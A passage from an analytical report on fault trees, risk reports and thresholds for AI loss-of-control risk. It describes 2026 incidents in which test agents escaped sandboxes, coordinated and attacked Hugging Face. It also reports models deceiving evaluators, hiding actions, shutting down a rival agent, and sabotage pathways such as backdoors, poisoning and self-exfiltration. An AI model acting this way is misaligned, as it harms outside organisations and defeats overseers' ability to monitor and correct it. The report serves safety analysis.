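The bottom right figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that the staff overestimated their gains. Gains on human tasks also raise total research effort by a smaller factor, because research needs computing power for experiments too. But 9 percent is an average over the whole period. If AI had no effect during the first eight points and all of the fourfold gain came during the last eight, the recent figure would be 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold.

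Even a self-sustaining acceleration might stop well short of superintelligence. A shortage of computing power, data or human judgement could weaken the loop, and progress might be rapid only on tasks that a computer can easily check, such as programming and mathematics. Still, analysts can try to measure the loop's strength. ASI-PATH models a single seed AI, but in 2026 the system that may be improving itself is a company, with its staff, computers and tens of thousands of agents. An updated tree could include "the loop's strength passes 1" as an event and place the possible bottlenecks among the takeoff limits.

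### Containment in the summer of 2026

OpenAI ran the July tests to find out what its models could do, so it used fewer safeguards than for its public products. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. Many of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board were among those 198. The agents found flaws in shared software, reached the internet, and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected the alarm to the attack the next day.

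OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes four layers of protection that could have prevented or limited the damage:

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Protections used in public products, such as automatic review of actions | OpenAI did not apply them to these tests |
| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | It covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests |
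| Sandbox | It was in place, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws |
| Escalation by staff | A team saw early signs in late May, but their significance did not reach the people who dealt with the July outage |

The safeguards failed together, but the agents did not defeat all of them. The first two were absent because of the test setting, so only the sandbox and an alert staff remained, which reduced the fault tree's cut set from four members to two.

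A tree can represent this with a house event, a condition that the analyst switches on or off before calculating. Suppose that a sandbox fails in one run out of 100, that two further safeguards each miss one escape in ten, and that all three fail independently. An ordinary run leads to an uncontrolled escape one time in 10,000, while a test run without the two extra safeguards does so one time in 100. If only 1 percent of runs are tests, they account for about half of the total risk. An analyst who examined only the safeguards on public products would miss the risk from test runs.

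OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the missing layers matter. Using the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than 100-fold. OpenAI also believes that the reasoning monitors it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But it made both assessments after the break-in, when it knew what to look for, so they probably overstate how well these safeguards would work against unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's account or its planned remedies, which were outside the scope of their investigation.

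The agents also failed together. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. If one isolated agent in 1,000 can find a way out, a test with 1,000 agents produces one escape on average, but if that agent can tell the others, its discovery may let out hundreds. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

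Existing models had only some of these branches. ASI-PATH includes an AI that escapes containment and people who build one without containment, but it has no event for a developer that suspends safeguards during a test, or for separate AI systems that cooperate against their restrictions. The 2026 bow-tie for loss of control lists power-seeking as a threat, but none of its six threats is specifically about groups of agents. The control diagrams by Carlucci and colleagues come closer, because they cover warnings that arrive too late and decisions that nobody has clear authority to make. OpenAI is addressing the same problems by clarifying who can stop a run and, for the most severe alerts, requiring staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

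Other developers have disclosed similar events. Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and gained access to real organisations. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* explains that in some of the incidents across the industry, configuration errors had left a route to the internet open, so the models did not have to defeat a barrier. These models had also been told that they were in a simulation. In such a case, a model may do real damage because it treats real systems as simulated.

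That explanation does not cover every case. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic found it very hard to divert the model from this attack, even after telling it the people were real.

In November, the software company WorkOS said that an agent had escaped from an outside researcher's sandbox and taken customer records from an internal sales tool, as Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them.

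A list of incidents does not give a failure rate, because nobody has published how many comparable runs ended without trouble. The list may also grow simply because companies have started looking. In one study that did count all its runs, the UK institute saw agents take unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*), or 8 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 4 to 15 percent. This rate could serve as a first value for a basic event, but only for similar agents under similar test conditions.

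### How far this evidence reaches

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell counts the OpenAI episode among "significant loss of control events". The episode fits the literal wording of the EU Code of Practice, but it is far from the outcomes at the top of Barrett and Baum's or Carlsmith's trees, because people stopped the agents and nobody lost power over anything larger than some computer systems.

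The agents' motives also differed from those in most takeover scenarios. They wanted to pass a test, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Many had the right answer days earlier but kept going because they expected a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include. Some refused to take part and called the attack unethical, but others stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is modest evidence for one step in Carlsmith's argument, that systems may seek power as a means to an ordinary goal.

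It also bears on the dispute between Bostrom and Goertzel. Goertzel expected an AI to reveal its bad values before it could deceive people well, and these agents did reveal their intentions in plain language for weeks. But his position is less reassuring now, because the people who could have stopped the agents did not see or understand the signs in time. An analyst using the 2017 model might therefore raise their estimate of the probability that containment fails, even while agreeing with Goertzel about deception.

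Raising the probability that containment fails from 51 to 70 percent would increase that model's estimate of catastrophe from 25 to 35 percent. Even certainty that containment fails would raise the estimate only to 50 percent, because the remaining factors concern whether a superintelligent system would have safe goals. One argument for a large increase in the containment figure is that a system far more capable than these agents should be harder to contain. However, the July tests ran without safeguards that OpenAI already had, and the company has since tightened its controls and paused some training, which supports a smaller increase. No incident so far has tested stronger safeguards against a superintelligent system, so the size of the change is a matter of judgement.

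## Pathways in AI developers' risk reports

Most of the models described so far concern AI systems that nobody has built yet. Developers also have to decide whether the systems they already run could do something that later leads to a catastrophe. Anthropic has used lists of pathways to address this question since October 2025, when it released a pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025).

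Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe the pilot report they wrote as practice for future obligations. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling catastrophic risks, required a written case about misalignment only for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research, and Opus 4 could not. Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 also fell below this threshold, but by February 2026 such judgments were becoming difficult to make confidently and more subjective than the company would like. It had therefore committed to writing a report regardless, which became its *Sabotage Risk Report*.

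The same month, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) extended the assessment to all the company's models and added the dangers of automated research and of chemical and biological weapons. A second edition, published on 14 August, describes the situation on 15 July and focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable system that Anthropic uses only internally.

| Report | Main models | Pathways | Rating |
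|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Opus 4 | Nine | Very low but not negligible |
| Sabotage report, February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Eight | Very low but not negligible |
| Risk report, February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Eight | Very low but not negligible |
| Risk report, August 2026 | Mythos 5, Model 2 | Eight | Low |

The ratings cover only sabotage or misalignment. In November 2026, Anthropic still rated this risk as low for its newer model, Mythos 5.2, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi.

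### The outcome and the list

In the pilot, the top event is a misaligned autonomous action that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. This comes much earlier than the global catastrophe in Barrett and Baum's tree. Anthropic expects that loss of control would happen through this kind of sabotage, so ruling out sabotage would also rule out loss of control by that route. The pilot excludes cases in which people's harmful intentions play a central part.

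In February, Anthropic added a rough threshold, giving priority to sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, for example from 4 percent to at least 6 percent. Anthropic uses this threshold to decide which kinds of sabotage deserve attention, not to estimate what Opus 4.6 would do.

The February and August reports list the same eight pathways:

- broad underperformance on safety research
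- targeted sabotage of safety research
- code backdoors that help future misaligned models
- poisoned training data for future models
- an AI copying itself out of the company and operating on its own
- a lasting unauthorised deployment inside the company
- sabotage of research at other major AI developers
- sabotage of decisions within major governments

Backdoors and poisoned data cause most of their harm through a later model, so the risk from today's system depends partly on future systems.

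The pilot had a ninth pathway, in which a model leaks information to damage its developer. Anthropic was least able to rule out this pathway, but also considered it the furthest from direct catastrophic harm. Dropping it probably lowers the total only slightly, because a leak would need many further steps to become a catastrophe.

The definition of the outcome also changed between February and August. The February version included innocent mistakes in high-stakes work, but the August version excludes them and covers only misaligned behaviour. Anthropic raised its rating even though it was counting fewer kinds of harm. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects to the narrower definition, arguing that the events at OpenAI that summer were mostly incidental harm caused by agents pursuing other goals.

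### From general evidence to a judgement

The pilot begins with three claims about Opus 4 as a whole:

1. It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when someone asks it to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next, though it may misbehave in rare contexts.

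Several tests support the second claim. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a harmless main task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing the harmful one. With extended reasoning, Opus 4 kept mentioning the side task, which made it easy to catch. In another test, Opus 4 tried to do research badly on purpose. Its work was generally either still adequate or so obviously sabotaged that a weaker monitor could catch it. Anthropic warned that better prompting might have produced noticeably stronger results.

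After the general claims, Anthropic goes through the pathways one at a time. For each, it states how much reassurance comes from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals, the company's ability to detect and respond to the behaviour, and any obstacles specific to that pathway. As a fault tree, the argument would look roughly like this:

```
A misaligned action contributes to a catastrophe  (OR)
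├── Broad underperformance on safety research  (AND)
│   ├── The model is able to do it
│   ├── The model is inclined to do it
│   ├── Monitoring and response fail
│   └── Obstacles specific to this pathway fail
├── Targeted sabotage of safety research  (AND)
│   └── The same four conditions
└── The other pathways, each with the same four conditions
```

A model that makes frequent mistakes is unlikely to carry out a long plan unnoticed, so the general evidence is strongly reassuring about pathways that require one, but less so about pathways where a single action could do the damage.

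Anthropic also considers whether Opus 4 could have distorted the evidence by deceiving its testers. It argues that a model pretending to be unreliable would have to resist heavy training for better performance and would gain little, since unreliable models receive less access and less important work. Opus 4 also fits a gradual trend across earlier models. For that trend to be misleading, models would have had to move quickly from being unreliable to being able and willing to fake unreliability.

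The argument that Opus 4 did not distort the tests of concealment relies in part on the first claim, that the model is bad at complex tasks. The claims therefore support one another and could fail together. Anthropic also discloses that its training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning, which was part of what the testers read.

The pilot report's evidence was already becoming outdated when the report was published. Anthropic had completed the main draft on 20 August 2025. During the later stages of METR's review, Anthropic's newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, began to show signs of recognising tests, and Anthropic concluded that the report did not cover them.

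By February, the argument relied less on the model's incompetence. Opus 4 had often made clear errors on tasks longer than tens of minutes, but Opus 4.6 was highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a specialist hours. Anthropic now began with reasons to expect that the model had no dangerous goals: experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty researchers had found in deliberately producing a subtly misaligned model. It then argued that its alignment assessment had found no such goals and that Opus 4.6 could not have undermined the assessment. Finally, it cited limits on what the model could do, including how well it could reason without writing its reasoning down.

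This order makes sense as models improve, but it relies more on the alignment assessment. The pilot could offer some reassurance even if the model had bad goals, because the model would probably have failed to act on them. A more capable model would be more likely to succeed, so an error in judging its goals would matter more.

### How the August report divides the harm

In August, Anthropic set out its reasoning about misalignment as a sum. The quantity at the top is not a probability but the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by the models, after safeguards have done their work. Anthropic divides it as follows:

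```
Expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour  (sum)
├── Natural misalignment, through the eight listed pathways  (sum)
│   ├── Known misalignment
│   ├── Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment
│   └── Unknown, severe and context-dependent misalignment
├── Natural misalignment, through unlisted pathways
└── Engineered misalignment
```

Misalignment is natural if it emerged from training unintentionally, and engineered if a person or an AI introduced it deliberately. It is severe if it could contribute to one of the listed pathways. Pervasive misalignment affects behaviour in so many situations that testers should come across it, while context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss.

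For each of the three lines under the listed pathways, Anthropic then multiplies three factors:

expected harm = probability that the misalignment exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

All of these terms receive words instead of numbers:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it exists | Share that safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low | Low |
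| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low in combination with harm | Low in combination with probability | Low |

Anthropic gives engineered misalignment a single rating of "low" and also considers the risk from unlisted pathways to be low. Its evidence includes many measurements, such as the share of researchers' work that a model could take over (62.8 percent for Model 2 and 50.3 percent for Mythos 5). But Anthropic does not convert these measurements into probabilities, which Murray and colleagues tried to do for cyberattacks.

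Almost the whole argument depends on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". Anthropic uses this term for the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight it relies on to assess and restrain them. Finding no sign of a dangerous goal is good evidence that none exists, unless the models have this ability. Anthropic recognises that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

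Anthropic argues that the risk from the listed pathways is very low, but it chose the higher rating of "low" because it had become less certain. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* links the higher rating to tests in which Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work and shut down a rival agent.

thezvi points out that the rating could hardly have been lower. A sum can't be smaller than any of its parts, and Anthropic had already rated engineered misalignment as low.

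### Weak points in the August argument

Anthropic concludes from four lines of evidence that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Evidence from earlier models and the alignment assessment each make it "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately harmful training and a review of how the company trained these particular models each make it "somewhat unlikely".

Whether that step is sound depends on how far the four lines are independent. Suppose "unlikely" means 20 percent, "somewhat unlikely" means 35 percent, and each line on its own moved an observer there from an even chance. If they are fully independent, the odds multiply:

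0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.25 ≈ 0.018

That is a probability of about 1.8 percent, which most people would call very unlikely. But if all four lines reflected the same evidence, the combined probability would be much higher. At least two of them share an assumption, because neither the record of earlier models nor the alignment assessment would reveal much about a model that could hide its goals.

Anthropic's case that safeguards would prevent most of the harm has a different structure. For reversible threats inside the company, it argues that a misaligned model would probably need several attempts, that many of these would happen where monitors could see them, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then prevent the harm. Anthropic uses this chain to argue for safety, whereas Carlsmith used one to argue for danger, but the probabilities multiply in the same way, so four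 steps at 90 percent each give only 66 percent overall.

A monitor is more likely to catch a model that makes many attempts. If it catches 30 percent of attempts, and each attempt is independent, it has a 97 percent chance of catching at least one of ten, but only a 30 percent chance of catching a model that needs one attempt. thezvi adds that the dangerous kind of misbehaviour might not look different from the minor kinds that developers already see and tolerate. If so, staff could see the evidence without recognising it.

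Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discloses that an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside system in January, during a misconfigured test. Anthropic rated that model's sabotage risk the following month but discovered the incident only in August. The incident is weak evidence about the model's goals, because the model had been told that it was in a simulation, but it is stronger evidence that a serious event could go unnoticed for months.

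The report claims only that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm if a model had pervasive misalignment that Anthropic did not know about. thezvi considers even this too optimistic, because such misalignment would already have escaped detection in training and testing, and the remaining safeguards may work less well than usual against such a model.

He also questions the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. A model might misbehave only in one narrow context, when it is confident that nobody is testing it. Testers would then rarely see the bad behaviour, but it could be common in actual use.

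The claim about unlisted pathways has the least support. Anthropic's main argument is that it looked carefully for other pathways and that the eight it lists cover those it could think of. But a company naturally prepares for the dangers on its own list. In thezvi's view, Anthropic's ability to handle those eight would be good evidence about other dangers only if it had not planned for the eight in advance. Still, Anthropic gives unlisted pathways their own term in the sum, so readers can disagree with the rating.

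The August report also contains Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. One concern in the review, according to thezvi, is that training may have affected how well the models do on the alignment assessment. A model can be a useful critic, but it is not an independent check if it shares the weaknesses of the systems under review.

### How this differs from a fault tree

Adding expected harms, unlike adding probabilities, does not need the rare event approximation. If two pathways each have a 10 percent chance of causing 100 units of harm, their combined expected harm is 20 units whether or not they tend to happen together. The sum can still overstate the total if the harms overlap, as when both pathways end in humanity permanently losing control, which can happen only once.

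Inside each term, dependence matters as much as ever. A fault tree would show "the model has strong covert capabilities" as a common cause beneath all eight pathways. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of this is 5 percent. Without such capabilities, each pathway has a 0.01 percent chance of leading to serious harm, and with them, each has a 5 percent chance. Taking the pathways as independent within each case gives:

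| Case | Probability of the case | Chance that at least one pathway succeeds | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strong covert capabilities | 95% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| Strong covert capabilities | 5% | 34% | 1.7% |

The total is about 1.8 percent, and 96 percent of it comes from the unlikely case. Halving the chance of covert capabilities would reduce the total to 0.9 percent, while halving every pathway's risk in the ordinary case would barely change it. A reviewer who assessed the eight pathways one at a time, always assuming the ordinary case, would therefore see only tiny risks and miss nearly all of the total.

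Anthropic recognises this common cause in its written argument but doesn't calculate its effect. In the pilot, the company said it did not understand the pathways well enough for its staff to agree on a precise probability. That is a reasonable ground for omitting a figure such as 0.3 percent, but not for omitting ranges. Without them, readers can't tell whether "very low" means one in a hundred or one in a million, or how much the risk grew when the rating changed to "low".

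A report's description of a safeguard can also claim more than the evidence supports. In April 2026, Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview three days after releasing it. One correction clarified that testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. A fault tree would list the failure of that component and the failure of the whole system as separate events, so a good test result for the component would not settle whether the system could fail.

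### METR's reviews

An outside reviewer can disagree with a risk report's argument without disagreeing with its conclusion. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February edition, METR decided that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of "very low". This did not commit METR to the view that the risk was high.

The August edition received a more favourable review in some respects. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The two judgements are compatible because a warning threshold should come well before the danger.

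The threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress. According to thezvi, METR estimated that a later internal model produced a speedup of about 1.9 times inside Anthropic, and possibly up to 3 times. If METR and Anthropic are measuring the same thing, this estimate cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. thezvi therefore disputes Anthropic's November decision that the similar Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it.

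Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They relied only on the internal version of the August report, so they could judge whether its evidence supported its claims but not whether the evidence was complete. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarises the outcome as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

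The terms of access affect how much such agreement is worth. Anthropic could have vetoed that review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the November review of automated research, METR also received extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing.

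Timing also affects the evidence. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and released its reviews on 12 March. For the later version, it drew on outside research and its own tests as well as material from Anthropic. By then, the public had been using the model for at least a month, so a reviewer could also consider that no catastrophe had followed. The pilot had left out most evidence from after Opus 4's release so that its argument could also apply to later, similar models.

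A month without incidents should reassure a reviewer more about pervasive misalignment than about context-dependent misalignment. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a model is pervasively misaligned, and that such a model would cause a noticeable incident within a month 90 percent of the time. A month without incidents lowers the probability of misalignment from 2 to 0.2 percent. If the misalignment is context-dependent and would cause a noticeable incident within a month only 5 percent of the time, the probability falls from 2 to 1.9 percent.

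This evidence also arrives after the decision to release the model, and it does not exist for a system like Model 2, which has no public users. Internal use can provide some of it, but only if the company's monitoring works, which is one of the claims under review.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in governing the company, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has separate sections on selecting reviewers, their access and what their reviews should contain. According to thezvi, when the August report appeared, the trust had not requested a review of it.

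### Other developers and safety cases

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines a single pathway, rogue deployments of AI agents inside the companies that develop them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated. Comparing the four companies makes it easier to notice a safeguard that one has and another lacks, whereas a list of pathways at one company does not show whether its competitors face the same risks. Because the report covers only one pathway, it does not give a total risk for any of the companies.

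OpenAI and Google DeepMind have organised their frameworks mainly around capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 listed deliberate underperformance, autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards as areas for further research, but did not set thresholds for them as it did for biological, chemical and cyber risks. These areas overlap with Anthropic's pathways, but a capability is only one of the conditions under each AND gate. A capability-based framework can indicate when to look more closely, but the other conditions require a separate analysis.

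That analysis can take the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 called for safety case reviews before the release of models that reach certain capability levels, and extended them to large internal deployments of systems with advanced research abilities. Its researchers had also proposed a narrow safety case based on inability, arguing that a model that fails a set of tests of stealth and situational awareness is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming. The argument resembles the pilot's claim that Opus 4 could not cover its tracks, and it no longer applies once a model passes the tests.

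A safety case uses much the same logic as a fault tree, but in reverse. A fault tree lays out how a catastrophe could happen, while a safety case has to show that every route to it is sufficiently unlikely. An unexamined route therefore undermines the conclusion of a safety case, whereas it only makes a fault tree incomplete. Anthropic's August report is close to a safety case because its overall rating depends on its claims about unlisted pathways and engineered misalignment.

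In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. The main change from a risk report would be that, under such a rule, an unconvincing case would delay the run. When METR found Anthropic's February case on automated research inadequate, the model was already in use.

Writing the case that early is harder because the model is not yet fully trained. The model has no record of use and few test results, so the developer must rely heavily on the expectation that it will resemble earlier ones. Anthropic's August assessment lists sudden changes in capability or behaviour with scale among its limitations, and such a change would be most likely in a much larger training run. A developer could repeat the case at several points during training, using tests of the partly trained model. Someone would also need the authority to reject the case, because the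 requirement would add little to a risk report beyond an earlier deadline if the company that wants to continue the run were the only judge.

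## Setting thresholds, choosing safeguards and meeting legal duties

Anyone with the authority to stop a training run or block a release needs a standard for judging the risk. One such standard is a risk tolerance, the level of risk that a developer, regulator or society has decided to accept. An analyst can work backwards from it through a fault tree to find out how reliable the safeguards must be.

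### From a tolerance to a test

A simple fault tree might have a single AND gate, in which people lose control of an AI system if it makes a serious attempt to escape their control and the safeguards fail to stop it. If the tolerated chance of losing control is 0.1 percent a year and the chance of a serious attempt that year is 5 percent, the safeguards must fail in no more than 2 percent of attempts (0.001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.02).

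This assumes only one attempt. A persistent system might make ten, and if each had an independent chance of success, the safeguards would have to stop all but about 0.2 percent of them.

Developers can estimate the failure rate by staging attempts, with people or AI systems playing the attacker. The 3/n rule gives the approximate number of staged attempts that the safeguards would have to stop without a single failure:

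| Chance of a serious attempt in a year | Highest acceptable failure rate | Staged attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 30 |
| 5% | 2% | 150 |
| 20% | 0.5% | 600 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 1,500 |

If the safeguards miss one staged attempt, the developer needs about 240 attempts instead of 150 to support a miss rate of at most 2 percent. The attempts must also differ from one another, because 150 versions of the same trick may reveal little more than one would. Even if the safeguards stop every staged attempt, the result supports only the claim that they stop at least 98 percent of attempts like these by attackers of this ability.

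No staged test can establish the 5 percent chance of an attempt, because that chance depends on what the system would choose to do unprompted. If the true chance is 20 percent, safeguards that fail 2 percent of the time leave a risk of 0.4 percent, four times the tolerance. Staged tests also can't show how the safeguards would perform against a system far more capable than the attackers in the test. Confirming directly that the risk is no higher than 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 years of operation without a loss of control.

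### Tolerances and indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for AI developers based on this kind of calculation. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, then uses a risk model to translate it into pairs of thresholds, one for a key risk indicator and one for a key control indicator. The risk indicator measures a source of danger, usually a capability, and the control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own.

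Their fictional example concerns cyberattacks. If a model scores 60 percent on the hacking benchmark Cybench, the developer must maintain a specified level of security to keep the annual risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent. Choosing any two of the tolerance (the 1 percent limit), the risk threshold (the Cybench score) and the control threshold (the security level) determines the third. In practice, developers have few safeguards against the most serious risks, so they can mainly adjust the model's capability. If the safeguards cannot reach the required level, development must stop until they can.

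The risk model has to show why a given score requires a given level of security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which adopts the same terms, says that developers should justify each pairing of score and security level in this way. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that such links are still difficult to establish with numbers.

Campos and colleagues propose eventually expressing a risk tolerance as probability multiplied by severity. This treats a 1 percent chance of $100 million in damage the same as a 0.001 percent chance of $100 billion, since both have an expected cost of $1 million. Where severity is hard to quantify, they suggest describing a scenario in words and setting a maximum probability for it. This second method suits loss of control better because a permanent loss has no agreed monetary value.

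Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratically legitimate process. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that had stated a tolerance in this form. Developers instead set one implicitly when they choose their safeguards, which makes it hard for outsiders to scrutinise. Until regulators act, the researchers want developers to state their tolerances openly and consult the public.

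A tolerance also needs a clear scope. Campos and colleagues describe it as a budget for total risk, which a developer can divide among capabilities. But the public faces the risk from all developers together. If ten developers each ran an independent risk of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of at least one loss of control within ten years would be about 9.5 percent. To keep the combined risk at 0.1 percent a year, each developer would have to keep its own risk to about 0.01 percent a year.

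Developers can do most of this work before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to weaken a threshold. They can use past trends to predict which capabilities the new model will have and prepare safeguards in time. They must still measure both indicators during training, because people could lose control of a model before its release.

### Which safeguard to improve

Importance measures show how much the probability of the top event depends on each basic event. They can help a developer decide which safeguard to improve first.

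In a tree made only of AND gates, the total is the product of all the factors, so halving any factor halves the total. Halving the 95 percent factor in Carlsmith's chain would therefore help as much as halving one of the 40 percent factors, and the choice between them depends on cost and feasibility. Cutting a fixed number of percentage points, by contrast, lowers the total more when the factor is smaller. Taking 20 points off a 40 percent factor halves the total, while taking 20 points off an 80 percent factor lowers it by a quarter.

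OR gates change this because improving one branch leaves the others as they were. The following tree has two pathways and one shared safeguard, monitoring:

```
People lose control  (OR)
├── The AI escapes from the company's computers  (AND)
│   ├── It tries to escape: 10%
│   ├── Access controls fail: 20%
│   └── Monitoring fails: 10%
└── The AI sabotages safety research  (AND)
    ├── It tries to sabotage research: 20%
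    ├── Code review fails: 40%
    └── Monitoring fails: 10%
```

Monitoring is the same event in both branches, so it fails for both or for neither. If all the other events are independent, the total is 0.1 × [1 − (1 − 0.02)(1 − 0.08)], or 0.98 percent. Changing one safeguard at a time gives:

| Safeguard | Total if its failure rate is halved | Total if it never fails | Total if it always fails |
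|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 0.49% | 0% | 9.8% |
| Code review | 0.59% | 0.20% | 2.2% |
| Access controls | 0.89% | 0.80% | 1.7% |

Halving the failure rate of monitoring still halves the total, because both pathways require monitoring to fail. Halving the failure rate of access controls lowers the total by only 9 percent, because most of the risk comes from sabotage.

The last two columns correspond to standard importance measures. Risk reduction worth, which shows where improvement could help most, is the present total divided by the total if the safeguard never failed. It is 4.9 for code review and 1.2 for access controls. Risk achievement worth is the total if the safeguard always failed, divided by the present total. It is 10 for monitoring, the safeguard whose loss would increase the total most.

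The most important safeguard may not be the best one to improve first. Halving monitoring failures would lower the total by 0.49 percentage points, and halving code review failures would lower it by 0.39. If the code review improvement cost a fifth as much, it would be much better value. The choice also depends on the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.6 percent, either improvement would be enough, but at 0.5 percent, only better monitoring would be enough by itself.

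These rankings depend on the inputs. If the chance of attempted sabotage were 2 percent instead of 20, improving access controls would help more than improving code review. Monitoring would still come first because it appears in every minimal cut set. Touzet and colleagues recommend using minimal cut sets and bottlenecks to direct limited resources to the scenarios that contribute most to the risk.

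### Requirements that need no probabilities

Touzet and colleagues compared risk management in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five fields combine probability estimates with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely the accident. For example, an aircraft must be able to climb safely even if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. A reactor must survive a sudden loss of coolant even if the most damaging single failure of a safety system happens at the same time.

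The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, relies most heavily on such requirements. It certifies a submarine only on evidence that someone can verify, such as measurements and test results, which rules out estimated probabilities. Engineers use probabilities for new hazards without a test record, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries, but only to improve the design.

Touzet and colleagues argue that AI needs both approaches, and that some outcomes are so severe that their probability must be zero. They concede that nobody can guarantee this for current AI systems. There is no complete list of accidents to test a general-purpose system against, the system may find ways around its rules, and developers cannot safely stage a real loss of control. They therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems.

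Deterministic requirements do not reduce the probability of an accident to zero, even for reactors. Meeting them shows only that a plant can survive a specified list of accidents. A proof about an AI system would be similarly limited, because it would depend on assumptions about the hardware, the users and the world.

A regulator with only a fault tree could set a more modest requirement, that no catastrophe follow from the failure of a single safeguard. Anyone can check this by counting the safeguards in each minimal cut set. The example with two pathways would pass, because each pathway requires two safeguards to fail. If the regulator had required three safeguards per cut set, OpenAI could not have run its July 2026 tests as it did, with only the sandbox and an alert staff as protection. Counting does not show whether one common cause could defeat all the safeguards, so the regulator would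 have to examine that separately.

### Which model should set the threshold?

At their 2026 workshop, Jackson and colleagues compared two ways to produce an estimate for a threshold. People behind both approaches helped write the comparison.

The first is the scenario-based method that Murray and colleagues applied to cyberattacks. It produces estimates such as "a 10 percent chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year", which a regulator can compare with the level of risk it will tolerate. The method also shows which step limits an attack, and so where a safeguard might help most.

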